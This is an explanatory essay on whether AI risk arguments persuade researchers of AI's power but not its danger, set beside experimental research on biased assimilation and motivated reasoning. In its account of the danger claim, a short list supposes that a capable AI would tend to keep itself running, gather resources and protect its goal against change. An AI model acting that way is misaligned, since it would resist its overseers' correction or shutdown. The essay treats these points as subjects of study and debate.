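# Whether AI risk arguments persuade researchers of AI's power but not its danger

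## The two claims in an AI risk argument, and the worry about how they are heard

Most arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe rest on two claims. The capability claim is that AI will become extremely powerful within a period the listener cares about. The danger claim is that such AI could cause a catastrophe, including for the people who build it. People who want to reduce the risk need their listeners to accept both claims. Some of them fear that technical audiences accept the capability claim, reject or forget the danger claim, and go to work on more powerful AI. Selective persuasion occurs when such an argument moves a listener towards the capability claim but little or not at all towards the danger claim.

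In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky described this worry in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023). He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He asked readers to imagine persuading a friend to care about AI risk by arguing (a) that AI could be really powerful and important within our lifetimes, and (b) that building it too quickly or incautiously could be dangerous. The speaker starts with (a), because the friend won't care about (b) without accepting some version of (a). But (a) is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts it before accepting (b) and tries to make sure that people or countries they like build powerful AI first.

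Karnofsky calls the friend's outlook the competition frame, which treats powerful AI mainly as a question of who builds it first. The caution frame treats it mainly as something that could be disastrous for everyone if rushed. He introduced both terms in a September 2021 *Cold Takes* essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky 2021), and predicted that people would overrate competition. One reason he gave was that misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. Another was that competition points towards work that is "lucrative, exciting and naturally easy to feel energy for". That second reason concerns what people want rather than what they find difficult, and it is absent from the 2023 story. He put serious weight on both frames himself and was unsure which was more useful.

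Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this story happen in "multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give examples, so nobody else can check his account. He was well placed to see such cases. His wife is Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours disclosed when it interviewed him, and he joined Anthropic himself in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* entry.

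He still thought efforts to raise awareness had done more good than harm, though he conceded one could argue that they had done net harm by increasing investment in AI. In a footnote on his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that a world without those efforts might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would have close to zero awareness of the risks and no community working on them. He thought that would be worse on balance, but gave no numbers for either side of the trade-off. The worry did lead him to change how he wrote. He chose the title "most important century" for an earlier series partly because he expected such a long time frame to bore the people he was most worried about, and he raised misaligned AI before he discussed how soon powerful AI might come.

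### What the two claims involve

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some writers use the term for machines far beyond people in every respect, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines an AI system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, for example by helping them win more games or classify more images correctly. Safety work includes finding out how a system reaches its answers and stopping it from making terrible judgements about images designed to fool it.

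The mathematician I. J. Good put the capability claim compactly in 1965. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an induction. He assumed that people can build a system δ times as capable as themselves, where δ is greater than 1, and that each system can build a successor at least δ times as capable as itself. After n generations, capability has then grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With a 10% gain each time, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers considered the second assumption crucial and allowed that diminishing returns might make it false.

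The danger claim needs more steps, and stranger ones. Burden et al. trace them mostly to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro:

- High intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very capable system need not have goals that people would call wise or kind.
- Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system that plans well will therefore tend towards all of these, whatever its goal is.
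- People find it very hard to specify a goal whose literal pursuit they would welcome. In Bostrom's example a system with the task of making paperclips converts the Earth, inhabitants included, into a paperclip factory.

It follows that a badly specified system endangers its builder as much as everyone else, however good the builder's intentions. This matters for the friend in the story, because someone who hears only that AI is dangerous may picture a weapon and want to get it before the other side does. Karnofsky counted vague warnings of danger among the risky messages, since "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful", and wanted people to hear specifically that AI could harm whoever makes it. Good's original passage shows how easily readers can miss the danger. It says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, and raises the danger only in a subordinate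 clause, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it.

### Where a listener can end up

A listener may accept both claims. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, did so in a conversation with Karnofsky published by GiveWell (2011), where he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts the capability claim without the danger claim. He expects the singularity, a point of runaway technological progress, in 2045, and Burden et al. describe him as much more optimistic than most about controlling the result. The astronomer Martin Rees came close to accepting neither claim, at least for this technology. His book *Our Final Century* covers many other catastrophes, but it compares belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

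Someone can consistently accept only the danger claim, because it is conditional: *if* anyone builds such a system, it could be disastrous. Karnofsky held roughly this position in 2012. The Singularity Institute, a small charity that has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to work out how to make a "Friendly" AGI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky replied that even if it built one, with a safety proof that a hundred experts had checked, he would put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. But he also doubted that AGI was imminent enough to matter or would be as powerful as the Institute supposed, in further objections that a LessWrong thread reproduced as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. By 2021 he had changed his view, and his forecast on Cold Takes gave a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and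 about 50% by 2060. His case shows that people do move between these positions, and not always in the direction that the worry predicts.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, regularly talks with college students and strangers on the street. In late 2025, the volunteer reported that the most common objection was that AI won't be very powerful, and the next most common was that nobody can do anything about it. Other safety advocates concluded that they should talk more about what AI can do and less about extinction, which is nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's advice. The two complaints may concern different audiences, since most people on the street are not machine learning engineers. They may also describe the same listener at two stages. Another participant in the discussion had technically minded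 friends who dismissed AI risk because they dismissed AI, and found that only using a coding agent themselves occasionally changed their minds. The same person complained that a disturbing number then failed to think through what building AGI would mean. All of this evidence is anecdotal, as Karnofsky's is, and newer systems can weaken disbelief in AI's power.

### Earlier versions of the worry

The general idea that warnings might backfire goes back at least to 2009. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2009) defined an attention hazard as the risk of merely drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already published. He applied this to his own field, conceding that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though "one likes to believe" otherwise. In August 2010 a reader of the GiveWell blog asked what would happen if a charity that set out to reduce existential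 risk "ended up bringing about the end of life", but did not suggest how this might happen.

Other critics did have mechanisms in mind, though rarely Karnofsky's later one. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, argued that the Singularity Institute was doing net harm because its staff made claims so incredible that they discredited the whole subject. This critic's worry was that the Institute persuaded too little. In July 2011 another contributor, in *Self-improving AGI*, feared that an informed public would turn violently against AGI projects, and recommended a low profile in later years so that a friendly AGI could go ahead. Karnofsky's own charge in May 2012, that the Institute's arguments would increase the risk of catastrophe if people accepted them, sounds closest, but his reason concerned design. He thought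 the Institute was steering builders towards AI that acts on its own conclusions, when software that only displays them, as Google Maps displays a route, would be safer.

The version of the worry about racing first concerned soldiers and governments. Chalmers had discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, and reported the result in a footnote to the 2010 paper. The consensus was that the US military would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (December 2013), Tomasik worried about spreading the idea of an arms race, since a friend had pointed out that governments might take it seriously and start earlier. Tomasik asked around privately before posting, and the consensus was that sharing it on LessWrong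 would do more good than harm. A commenter on the post wrote that one can't warn of the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power".

Meanwhile the Institute was counting on warnings to work. In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), proposed approaching leading researchers directly, including Shane Legg, who had already co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He held up as examples scientists such as Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project because of the destructive power of the bomb it was building. In 2013 the LessWrong post *MIRI strategy* went further and urged the Institute to make mass persuasion about unfriendly AI its top priority. The Institute's own history gave some reason for hope, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000 to build advanced AI and it later turned to safety instead.

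### Four routes from the warning to the work

Someone who hears the two-part argument and later takes a job in capabilities work may have wanted the danger claim to be false. A person with a career or a fortune to make in AI has an obvious reason to want that. Letting a desired conclusion steer one's reasoning is called motivated reasoning. A related habit, biased assimilation, is judging evidence to be stronger when it supports what one already believes or wants to believe. It is also possible that the listener had no such wish and just couldn't follow the danger claim, as in Karnofsky's story.

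A listener can also understand the danger claim, believe it, and build anyway. The West Point cadets reasoned that the risks of American AI were real but that the risks of Chinese AI seemed far greater. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled such a race and found that each team has an incentive to finish first if the first AI will be very powerful. Even Cold Takes acknowledged that someone in the caution frame might favour moving fast, so that one country gains a long enough lead to slow down safely. Finally, the argument may have changed none of the listener's beliefs and only drawn their attention to AI, which they then found interesting, as in Bostrom's attention hazard.

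These routes all end in the same job, but they predict different answers when someone asks the listener about it.

| Route | Capability claim | Danger claim | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated rejection | Accepts | Can restate it, rates it low, has objections ready | Rejection grows with what the listener stands to lose; a clearer explanation helps little |
| Difficulty | Accepts | Rates it low or has no settled view; restates it badly | Personal stake makes little difference; a clearer explanation raises belief |
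| "We should build it first" | Accepts | Rates it high | Expects others to build it anyway, and less carefully |
| Attention only | Much as before | Much as before | News of AI with no argument attached would have had the same effect |

Only motivated rejection and difficulty would leave researchers persuaded of AI's power but not its danger. If the people building powerful AI rate the danger high, that is evidence against both and for the race argument. If they rate it low, the rating alone doesn't show whether they have a motive to reject the claim or have misunderstood it. To find out, an investigator has to vary the stakes or how the danger is explained.

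A listener may also rate the danger low without having dodged or misunderstood the argument. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk and knew the argument well. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. A high rating can also be misread, because a respondent who agrees that AI is dangerous may mean that it is dangerous in the hands of China or a rival company, which is compatible with planning to build it first. Testing the danger claim therefore requires asking about the danger to the builders themselves.

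## How people judge evidence against what they believe

Motivated rejection is based on the assumption that people judge an argument more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. The best-known experiment on that assumption was about the death penalty, not AI. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents the same pair of studies, and both groups said the evidence had strengthened their own side. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, they concluded that people rate unwelcome evidence as weaker (biased assimilation) and that mixed evidence therefore drives opposed groups further apart (belief polarization). Later writers often treat these conclusions as one, but later experimenters have repeatedly found biased assimilation and mostly failed to find belief polarization.

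### The death penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class about whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred murder, and whether they thought research supported their views. The psychologists then picked 48 students with strong, consistent views, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies with opposite results. One study compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the penalty. For some students the before-and-after study found a deterrent effect, and for others the study of neighbouring states did, so a general preference for one method can't explain the experiment's results.

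Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment decades later and set out its steps. For each of the two studies, a student:

1. read a card with only the result on it, and rated from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their support for the death penalty and their belief that it deters murder;
2. read a second card with the method and some criticisms of it, and rated from −8 to 8 how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was;
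3. wrote a short essay explaining those ratings;
4. rated once more how far their views had changed.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 and that of the study that found the opposite at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, so even the study that supported their view got a slightly negative rating. Ratings of how convincing each study was followed nearly the same pattern. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further towards the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that social science research "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

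That conclusion fits badly with what students reported after reading only the results, when both groups said they had moved in the direction of each result. Supporters went up 1.3 points after the result in favour of deterrence and down 0.7 after the result against it, while opponents went up 0.4 and down 0.9. They reported moving towards their own side, whichever study they had read, only after they read the methods and criticisms. In Guess and Coppock's rerun, though, each group reported almost no movement against its own side even from the bare results, so the original pattern is weak evidence that the criticisms gave people what they needed to resist unwelcome results.

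### Rating an argument and moving with it

People can judge an argument weak and still give it some weight. Edwards and Smith (1996) distinguished how strong a person rates an argument from how much they end up believing its conclusion, but still treated polarization as a logical consequence of biased ratings. Their reasoning works for mixed evidence if people weight each study as their ratings imply, because someone who counts the study that supports their view in full and discounts the one that opposes it will end up holding that view more strongly.

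Discounting a single unwelcome argument, though, can only reduce how far a person moves towards it. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, gave the example of climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1%. They think scientists would report warming almost regardless of the truth, so a new report raises their estimate only to 1.01%. They would rate the report as nearly worthless but still move slightly towards it. People move away from an argument only if something else happens too, such as anger at the speaker or a search that turns up better counterarguments than they had before.

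It is well established that people rate evidence lower when it contradicts what they believe. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), a meta-analysis comparing liberals and conservatives, treats selective evaluation of information as the prototypical form of partisan bias. Coppock, who is sceptical of much else in this literature, also accepts that people rate such evidence lower, but he points out that a reader with no preference for either answer could do the same.

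### Asking people how far they have moved

Lord and colleagues asked their students how far their views had moved, rather than measuring those views again after the experiment and subtracting the starting views. This is hard to judge accurately, and a student who has just written an essay against a study may instead report how strongly they disagree with it.

In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports one's existing views. It was associated with the attitude change that people reported. On capital punishment, the reported changes also polarized, generally more so among people with extreme views. But the researchers found no polarization when they compared attitudes measured before and after people saw the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured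 change directly in this way has found it.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted a change as genuine polarization when someone with a moderate view became extreme. When someone neutral arrived at a moderate view, they preferred to call it "articulating a position". They concluded that genuine polarization occurred but was infrequent. Their data also suggested that people's views changed because they thought about the topic, whatever evidence they had read. If so, even an accurate comparison of views before and after reading can mislead about the evidence's effect, since some of the change would have happened without it.

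Direct measurement can miss polarization because people already at the top of a scale can't score any higher, and these are the people the theory predicts will become more extreme. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought this was one reason polarization had been so hard to find. They also suspected that earlier experimenters had used arguments too dull to provoke resistance.

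### Arguing back

Taber and Lodge therefore took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes with six questions instead of one. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University.

In one task the students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it on a scale from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to be fair and set their feelings aside. Students with strong feelings or a good knowledge of politics still rated their own side's arguments clearly higher. They also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked the second group to write down their thoughts, the students put more effort into criticizing opposing arguments than into supporting ones they agreed with.

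A researcher with a motive to reject the danger claim should have objections ready, while one who never understood the claim should not. Reading time alone wouldn't distinguish the two, since people read slowly when they find something hard as well as when they want to reject it.

In the other task, students saw a screen of 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and could open eight. They tended to open those from their own side, even though they had been told to read even-handedly so that they could explain the issue to other students. Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes then became more extreme, especially among students who knew most about politics.

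Coppock accepted all of these findings except the last. The students chose their own reading, so supporters of gun control saw more arguments for gun control and may simply have moved in the direction of what they read. When David Redlawsk and colleagues randomly varied the amount of unwelcome information on a similar screen in 2010, small amounts had no detectable effect and larger amounts moved people towards the information. Redlawsk's team took this to mean that motivated reasoners resist unwelcome information until they reach a tipping point. Coppock thought it simpler to say that people responded to the evidence, and that more evidence had a larger effect.

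### Experiments with a comparison group

Guess and Coppock reran the 1979 experiment with people recruited online, giving 118 of them one report on each side, as Lord and colleagues had. Their answers were similar to those at Stanford. In the table below, a positive gap means the group preferred the study that found deterrence, and a positive change means it reported moving towards supporting the death penalty or believing in deterrence.

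| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, rerun | Opponents, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rated quality | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Gap in how convincing | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Reported change in support | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

On these numbers alone, polarization replicates strongly. But Guess and Coppock also randomly gave other participants different pairs of reports, which Lord and colleagues had not done.

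This matters because an effect is a difference between two situations. Y(pos) is the view a person would express after favourable information, Y(neg) is the view they would express after unfavourable information, and Y(control) is the view they would express after none. The information has backfired on that person if Y(pos) − Y(control) is below zero, or if Y(neg) − Y(control) is above zero. Nobody can observe the same person in both situations, but with random assignment researchers can estimate the average difference within a group, such as everyone who opposed the death penalty beforehand.

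*Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists 686 people in the death penalty experiment, including 287 supporters and 395 opponents. Each read two reports, which could be favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. Among both supporters and opponents, those who read two favourable reports believed more strongly that the death penalty deters crime than those who read two unfavourable ones, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Their support for the death penalty was also higher, but by less, at 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents.

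The same data allow a fairer test of the 1979 claim that mixed evidence polarizes people. If it does, supporters who read one report on each side should believe more in deterrence than supporters who read two inconclusive reports, and opponents should believe in it less. Guess and Coppock estimated that both groups believed in it slightly more, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. Only the estimate for opponents was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was in the opposite direction from what polarization predicts.

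They ran two more experiments on other topics. One, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when backlash seemed especially likely. Some participants saw an invented study linking strict gun laws to fewer deaths and injuries, some saw one linking them to more, and some saw neither. The study linking strict laws to more deaths and injuries reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. It had no clear effect on opponents, and neither study had much effect on a broader index of views on gun policy.

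In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of an increase raised the wage that supporters wanted by $1.40 and the wage that opponents wanted by $0.60, compared with people who watched one video on each side. Two videos against an increase lowered those wages by $1.70 and $0.70. The one hint of polarization was that answers in one of the groups that watched a video on each side spread out more than in a group that watched neutral videos. That could mean that people had moved in opposite directions, or that they had moved the same way by different amounts.

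Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates showed views moving in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates are averages, so the views of a minority may still have moved the other way, as Guess and Coppock acknowledged.

Their tables also give some evidence on whether unwelcome information moves people *less*, a question closer to selective persuasion. The 24 estimates make 12 pairs, each comparing how far the same information moved supporters and opponents. In ten of the pairs, it moved the people who disagreed with it further than the people who agreed. Many of the differences are tiny, and people who already agree have less room to move. Still, if disliking a conclusion greatly weakened the effect of evidence for it, most pairs should have shown the opposite.

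### Corrections and opinion pieces

Research on corrections also supported the belief in backlash. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showed people mock news stories that corrected false beliefs about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and stem cell funding, and reported that some readers then held the false belief more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tried 36 versions of the design on a range of issues, and Guess and Coppock report that only one version backfired. Porter and Wood went on to test more than fifty other corrections and found no backfire.

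There are exceptions. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a false belief about vaccines could make people who disliked vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and they found this again in a second study. This effect was on what people intended to do, which is different from what they believed. There is also some evidence that tone matters. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against the political positions that each participant cared about most. Attitudes polarized only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

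In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argued from a series of randomized trials that people on opposite sides usually change their views in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts, so they stay about as far apart as before. The effects are small and partly fade. According to Coppock, an opinion piece or video typically moves people by about five percentage points, and between a third and a half of that effect remains after ten days.

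One of these trials, by Coppock and two colleagues, included 518 policy professionals, among them political staff, journalists and lawyers, as well as 860 people recruited online. The researchers randomly gave some participants an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and asked everyone for their view on a seven-point scale. Among the professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points towards the flat tax and Democrats 0.29. Among the people recruited online, Republicans moved 1.13 points and Democrats 0.54. Both parties moved in the same direction on average, but Republicans moved about twice as far, so "similar amounts" overstates how alike their responses were. The estimate for professional Democrats was also too imprecise to rule out no movement at all.

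*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is the transcript of a September 2023 discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists. They largely agreed that backlash is rare. James Druckman objected that Coppock had neither measured nor manipulated anyone's motives, so the results could not show that motivated reasoning doesn't happen. Andrew Little suggested that motivated reasoning may be why opposed groups fail to converge. He thought it had always been a mistake to assume that it implies backlash, because it will more often just weaken the effect of information. John Sides was more concerned that, outside the experiments, the parties have drifted apart on many issues. Most political messages tell people which side their own group is on, and Coppock had deliberately excluded such messages.

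### What carries over to AI risk

In most of these experiments, people considered one question and saw evidence that pointed one way or the other. An argument for AI risk makes two claims, that AI will be capable and that it will be dangerous, and a technical listener may welcome one and dislike the other. Evidence against deterrence cancels evidence for it, but the danger claim doesn't weaken the capability claim. So even a researcher who gives the danger claim no weight should hold the same view of the danger as before, not a more skeptical one.

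If the later results hold for AI, most technical readers should move somewhat towards the danger claim, even while calling it the weaker half of the argument. What researchers say about the argument would then be a poor guide to its effect. Someone who complains after a conversation that the case for danger had serious gaps may have gone from thinking a catastrophe very unlikely to thinking it merely unlikely. Karnofsky's story and others like it depend on somebody noticing how a listener reacted. A proper test would ask about each claim separately and compare people who had heard the argument with similar people who had not.

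Selective persuasion can still occur when backlash is rare, because a listener may move a good deal on power and only a little on danger. Even equal movement could make building AI look more attractive. For example, a listener might think there is a 30% chance of extremely powerful AI within their career, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. If the argument raises both figures by five percentage points, their overall estimate of catastrophe rises from 3% to about 5%. But their estimate of powerful AI *without* a catastrophe also rises, from 27% to about 30%, and an ambitious engineer might want to work towards that outcome. These numbers are made up, but they show how someone without any bias could come to think catastrophe is more likely and still be drawn to building AI.

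Fading effects could also matter, since part of the original worry was that researchers forget the danger claim. They see new evidence of AI's power all the time, but may hear the case for danger once and then forget it. Coppock's figures come from single messages about policy, so they can't show whether the effects of the two claims would fade at different rates. Unlike researchers, participants in most of these trials also didn't get to choose what they read.

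The largest gap is in what people had at stake. The students and online volunteers in these experiments cared about the death penalty or gun control, but presumably few had careers that depended on the answer.

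## When a conclusion threatens the reader's own work

If motivated rejection explains why AI risk arguments persuade researchers of AI's power but not its danger, researchers must be examining the danger claim more critically than the capability claim. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge conclusions that threaten them personally, usually about their health, intelligence or looks. The people in these studies were in a position more like an AI researcher's than students reading about the death penalty were, though none of them had a career at risk.

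### Looking harder at a bad result

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Each student wet a strip of paper with saliva and watched for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for some and bad news for others. Those who got bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and more of them repeated it. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that could have spoiled the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

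In another of their experiments, students read cards containing unflattering information about a fellow student's intelligence and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Participants who liked the student kept reading, hoping to find something kinder to say, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, according to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, as quoted in Decision Science News. Participants in these experiments stopped looking sooner when they liked what they saw, so they could favor a conclusion without misreading anything. An AI researcher could do the same by accepting the capability claim after one impressive demonstration but continuing to look for a flaw in the case for danger. That case has several steps, so a researcher who keeps looking will probably find one that looks weak.

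The saliva result may not show bias, though. Healthy students have good reason to think they are healthy, and it is sensible to double-check a test that contradicts a well-founded belief.

In 1987, Ziva Kunda found a way to separate the two explanations. She gave men and women an article saying that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but men showed no such difference. If heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article because they had drunk coffee for years without harm, the men who drank a lot should have doubted it too. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious.

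In a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, women read about research that supported a link between caffeine and fibrocystic breast disease and research that questioned it. Coffee drinkers believed in the link less than other women did. They were more critical of the parts that supported the link and less critical of the parts that questioned it, though they didn't seem to be paying less attention. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) described this as a general problem for health campaigns, whose messages are often least persuasive to the people they most concern.

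Coffee drinkers and AI researchers are both self-selected groups. A person who finds warnings about caffeine convincing may already have given it up, and a student who finds AI alarming may choose another field. People who build AI may therefore have thought the danger was low before they had any stake in it. A better comparison, suggested by the men in Kunda's study, would be between AI researchers and other computer scientists who know as much about the technology but don't earn their living by advancing it.

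### Disliking the remedy

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement about how far global temperatures would rise, along with a proposed policy. According to Duke Today (2014), only 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when the policy emphasized the free market and green technology. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy. But people on the left played down violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

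A remedy doesn't change how fast the planet is warming, so this looks like plain bias. But readers could also be using the remedy to judge the speaker. A Republican might reasonably suspect that someone who moves straight from a temperature forecast to a new tax chose a forecast that suits the tax. That reaction to the remedy would come from distrust, so a speaker the audience already trusted could avoid it.

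The claim that AI is dangerous threatens an AI researcher's work more than the claim that AI is powerful, because it often comes with a proposal to regulate or stop that work. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) suggested considering a temporary moratorium on AGI research and an "FDA for algorithms", named after the agency that approves drugs in the United States. If researchers show solution aversion, meaning they doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, they should rate the danger lower when an argument ends with a moratorium than when the same argument ends with more money for safety research. They might also rate AI's power lower, since denying either claim removes the case for a moratorium.

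### Good news and bad news about oneself

David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) measured beliefs directly, which Ditto and Lopez had not done. They ranked students in groups of ten by their scores on an intelligence test and by how attractive other participants found them. Each student estimated how likely they were to hold each rank, then learned whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of their group. The students received three of these comparisons and revised their estimates after each one.

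Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the right answer here. A student at rank *r* has a (10 − *r*)/9 chance of beating a random other member. A student who starts out thinking every rank equally likely has an expected rank of 5.5. One win should improve it to about 3.7 and one loss should worsen it to about 7.3, so good and bad news should move it equally far. Students followed the rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their revisions were much more erratic and took too little account of how strong the news was, and they were less keen to learn more. This difference did not appear in a control task where the ranks meant nothing. Eil and Rao also varied whether news was good separately from whether it matched what the student expected, and found that only whether it was good mattered, which is better evidence of a motive than the saliva test provides.

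Later attempts to find a good-news effect have had mixed results. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, Coutts compared news about people themselves, news about money and news with no value to them, and found no difference in how people updated on the three. Kai Barron's *Belief updating* tested news that affected only people's earnings and found no asymmetry between good and bad news. Kozakiewicz found a strong asymmetry using a newer design, but called the overall evidence inconclusive.

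Psychologists have argued for longer about a different task, which Tali Sharot and colleagues popularized in 2011. Participants estimate their own chance of a misfortune such as cancer, learn how common it is among similar people, and estimate their chance again. In most studies, people have changed their estimates more when the misfortune was less common than they had guessed. But a perfectly rational participant can seem biased on this task. Suppose a non-smoker estimates their own risk of a disease at 10% and the average risk at 30%, then learns that the average is 20%. The usual scoring treats this as bad news because 20% is higher than 10%, but it is good news for the non-smoker because the disease is rarer than they thought. If they still think their odds are lower than average by the same factor, they should reduce their own estimate to about 6%, which the scoring would record as becoming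 more optimistic after bad news.

Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, therefore ran the task with events that were neither good nor bad. They found a similar asymmetry in three experiments with 300 people in total, which suggested that the design was producing it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data, including a fourth experiment with 200 people. They argued that the asymmetry disappeared under most methods of analysis, though one measure in their table still shows it clearly in the pooled data. They then asked 100 new participants about events such as buying laundry detergent, using probabilities that left equal room for estimates to rise or fall, and found no asymmetry. Excluding cases like the non-smoker's made no difference.

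In *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022), Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues independently replicated the original effect. Healthy people updated their beliefs about negative events more after good news than after bad news, while people with depression did not. The results for positive events were inconclusive. The effect for negative events therefore seems repeatable, but it is less clear that wishful thinking causes it.

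For AI risk, it matters even more whether people resist a conclusion simply because it is bad news about the world. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with over 1,500 people on topics such as infant mortality, cancer survival and other people's happiness. On average, people didn't favour the more cheerful answer, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics or self-image.

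If Thaler is right, researchers won't resist the claim that AI is dangerous just because a catastrophe would be dreadful. They would need a more personal reason, such as not wanting to think that their life's work is harmful. Barron's result suggests that money alone is also a weak reason. But the sums in an economics laboratory are tiny compared with an AI company's stock options, and a salaried job usually also provides colleagues and a professional identity.

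### Whether expertise protects

People who evaluate evidence for a living, as AI researchers do, can still judge a study's method by whether they like its results. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal versions of a manuscript that described the same method but reported different results. Some versions supported the reviewers' likely view and others contradicted it. Reviewers rated the method as better when they liked the results. Mahoney had also left a mistake in the manuscript by accident, and about 71% of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome ones. Readers who dislike a conclusion can therefore find real errors that they would have missed if they had liked it.

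In 1993, Jonathan Koehler found that science graduate students rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, particularly if those beliefs were strong. So did practising scientists on opposite sides of the debate about extrasensory perception. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as whether the method was good, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Koehler thought some of this might be defensible, because a surprising result from an unfamiliar laboratory is more likely to be a mistake. His results suggest asking AI researchers which step of the risk argument fails and why, because an overall verdict leaves more room for bias.

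Skill with numbers might even make the problem worse. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has spent years testing two explanations of why people disagree about risks. The first is that most people rely on quick intuition, while scientists reason analytically. The second is that people use whatever reasoning ability they have to defend their group's beliefs. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan called the first explanation plausible but preferred the second. The two make opposite predictions about people who reason well.

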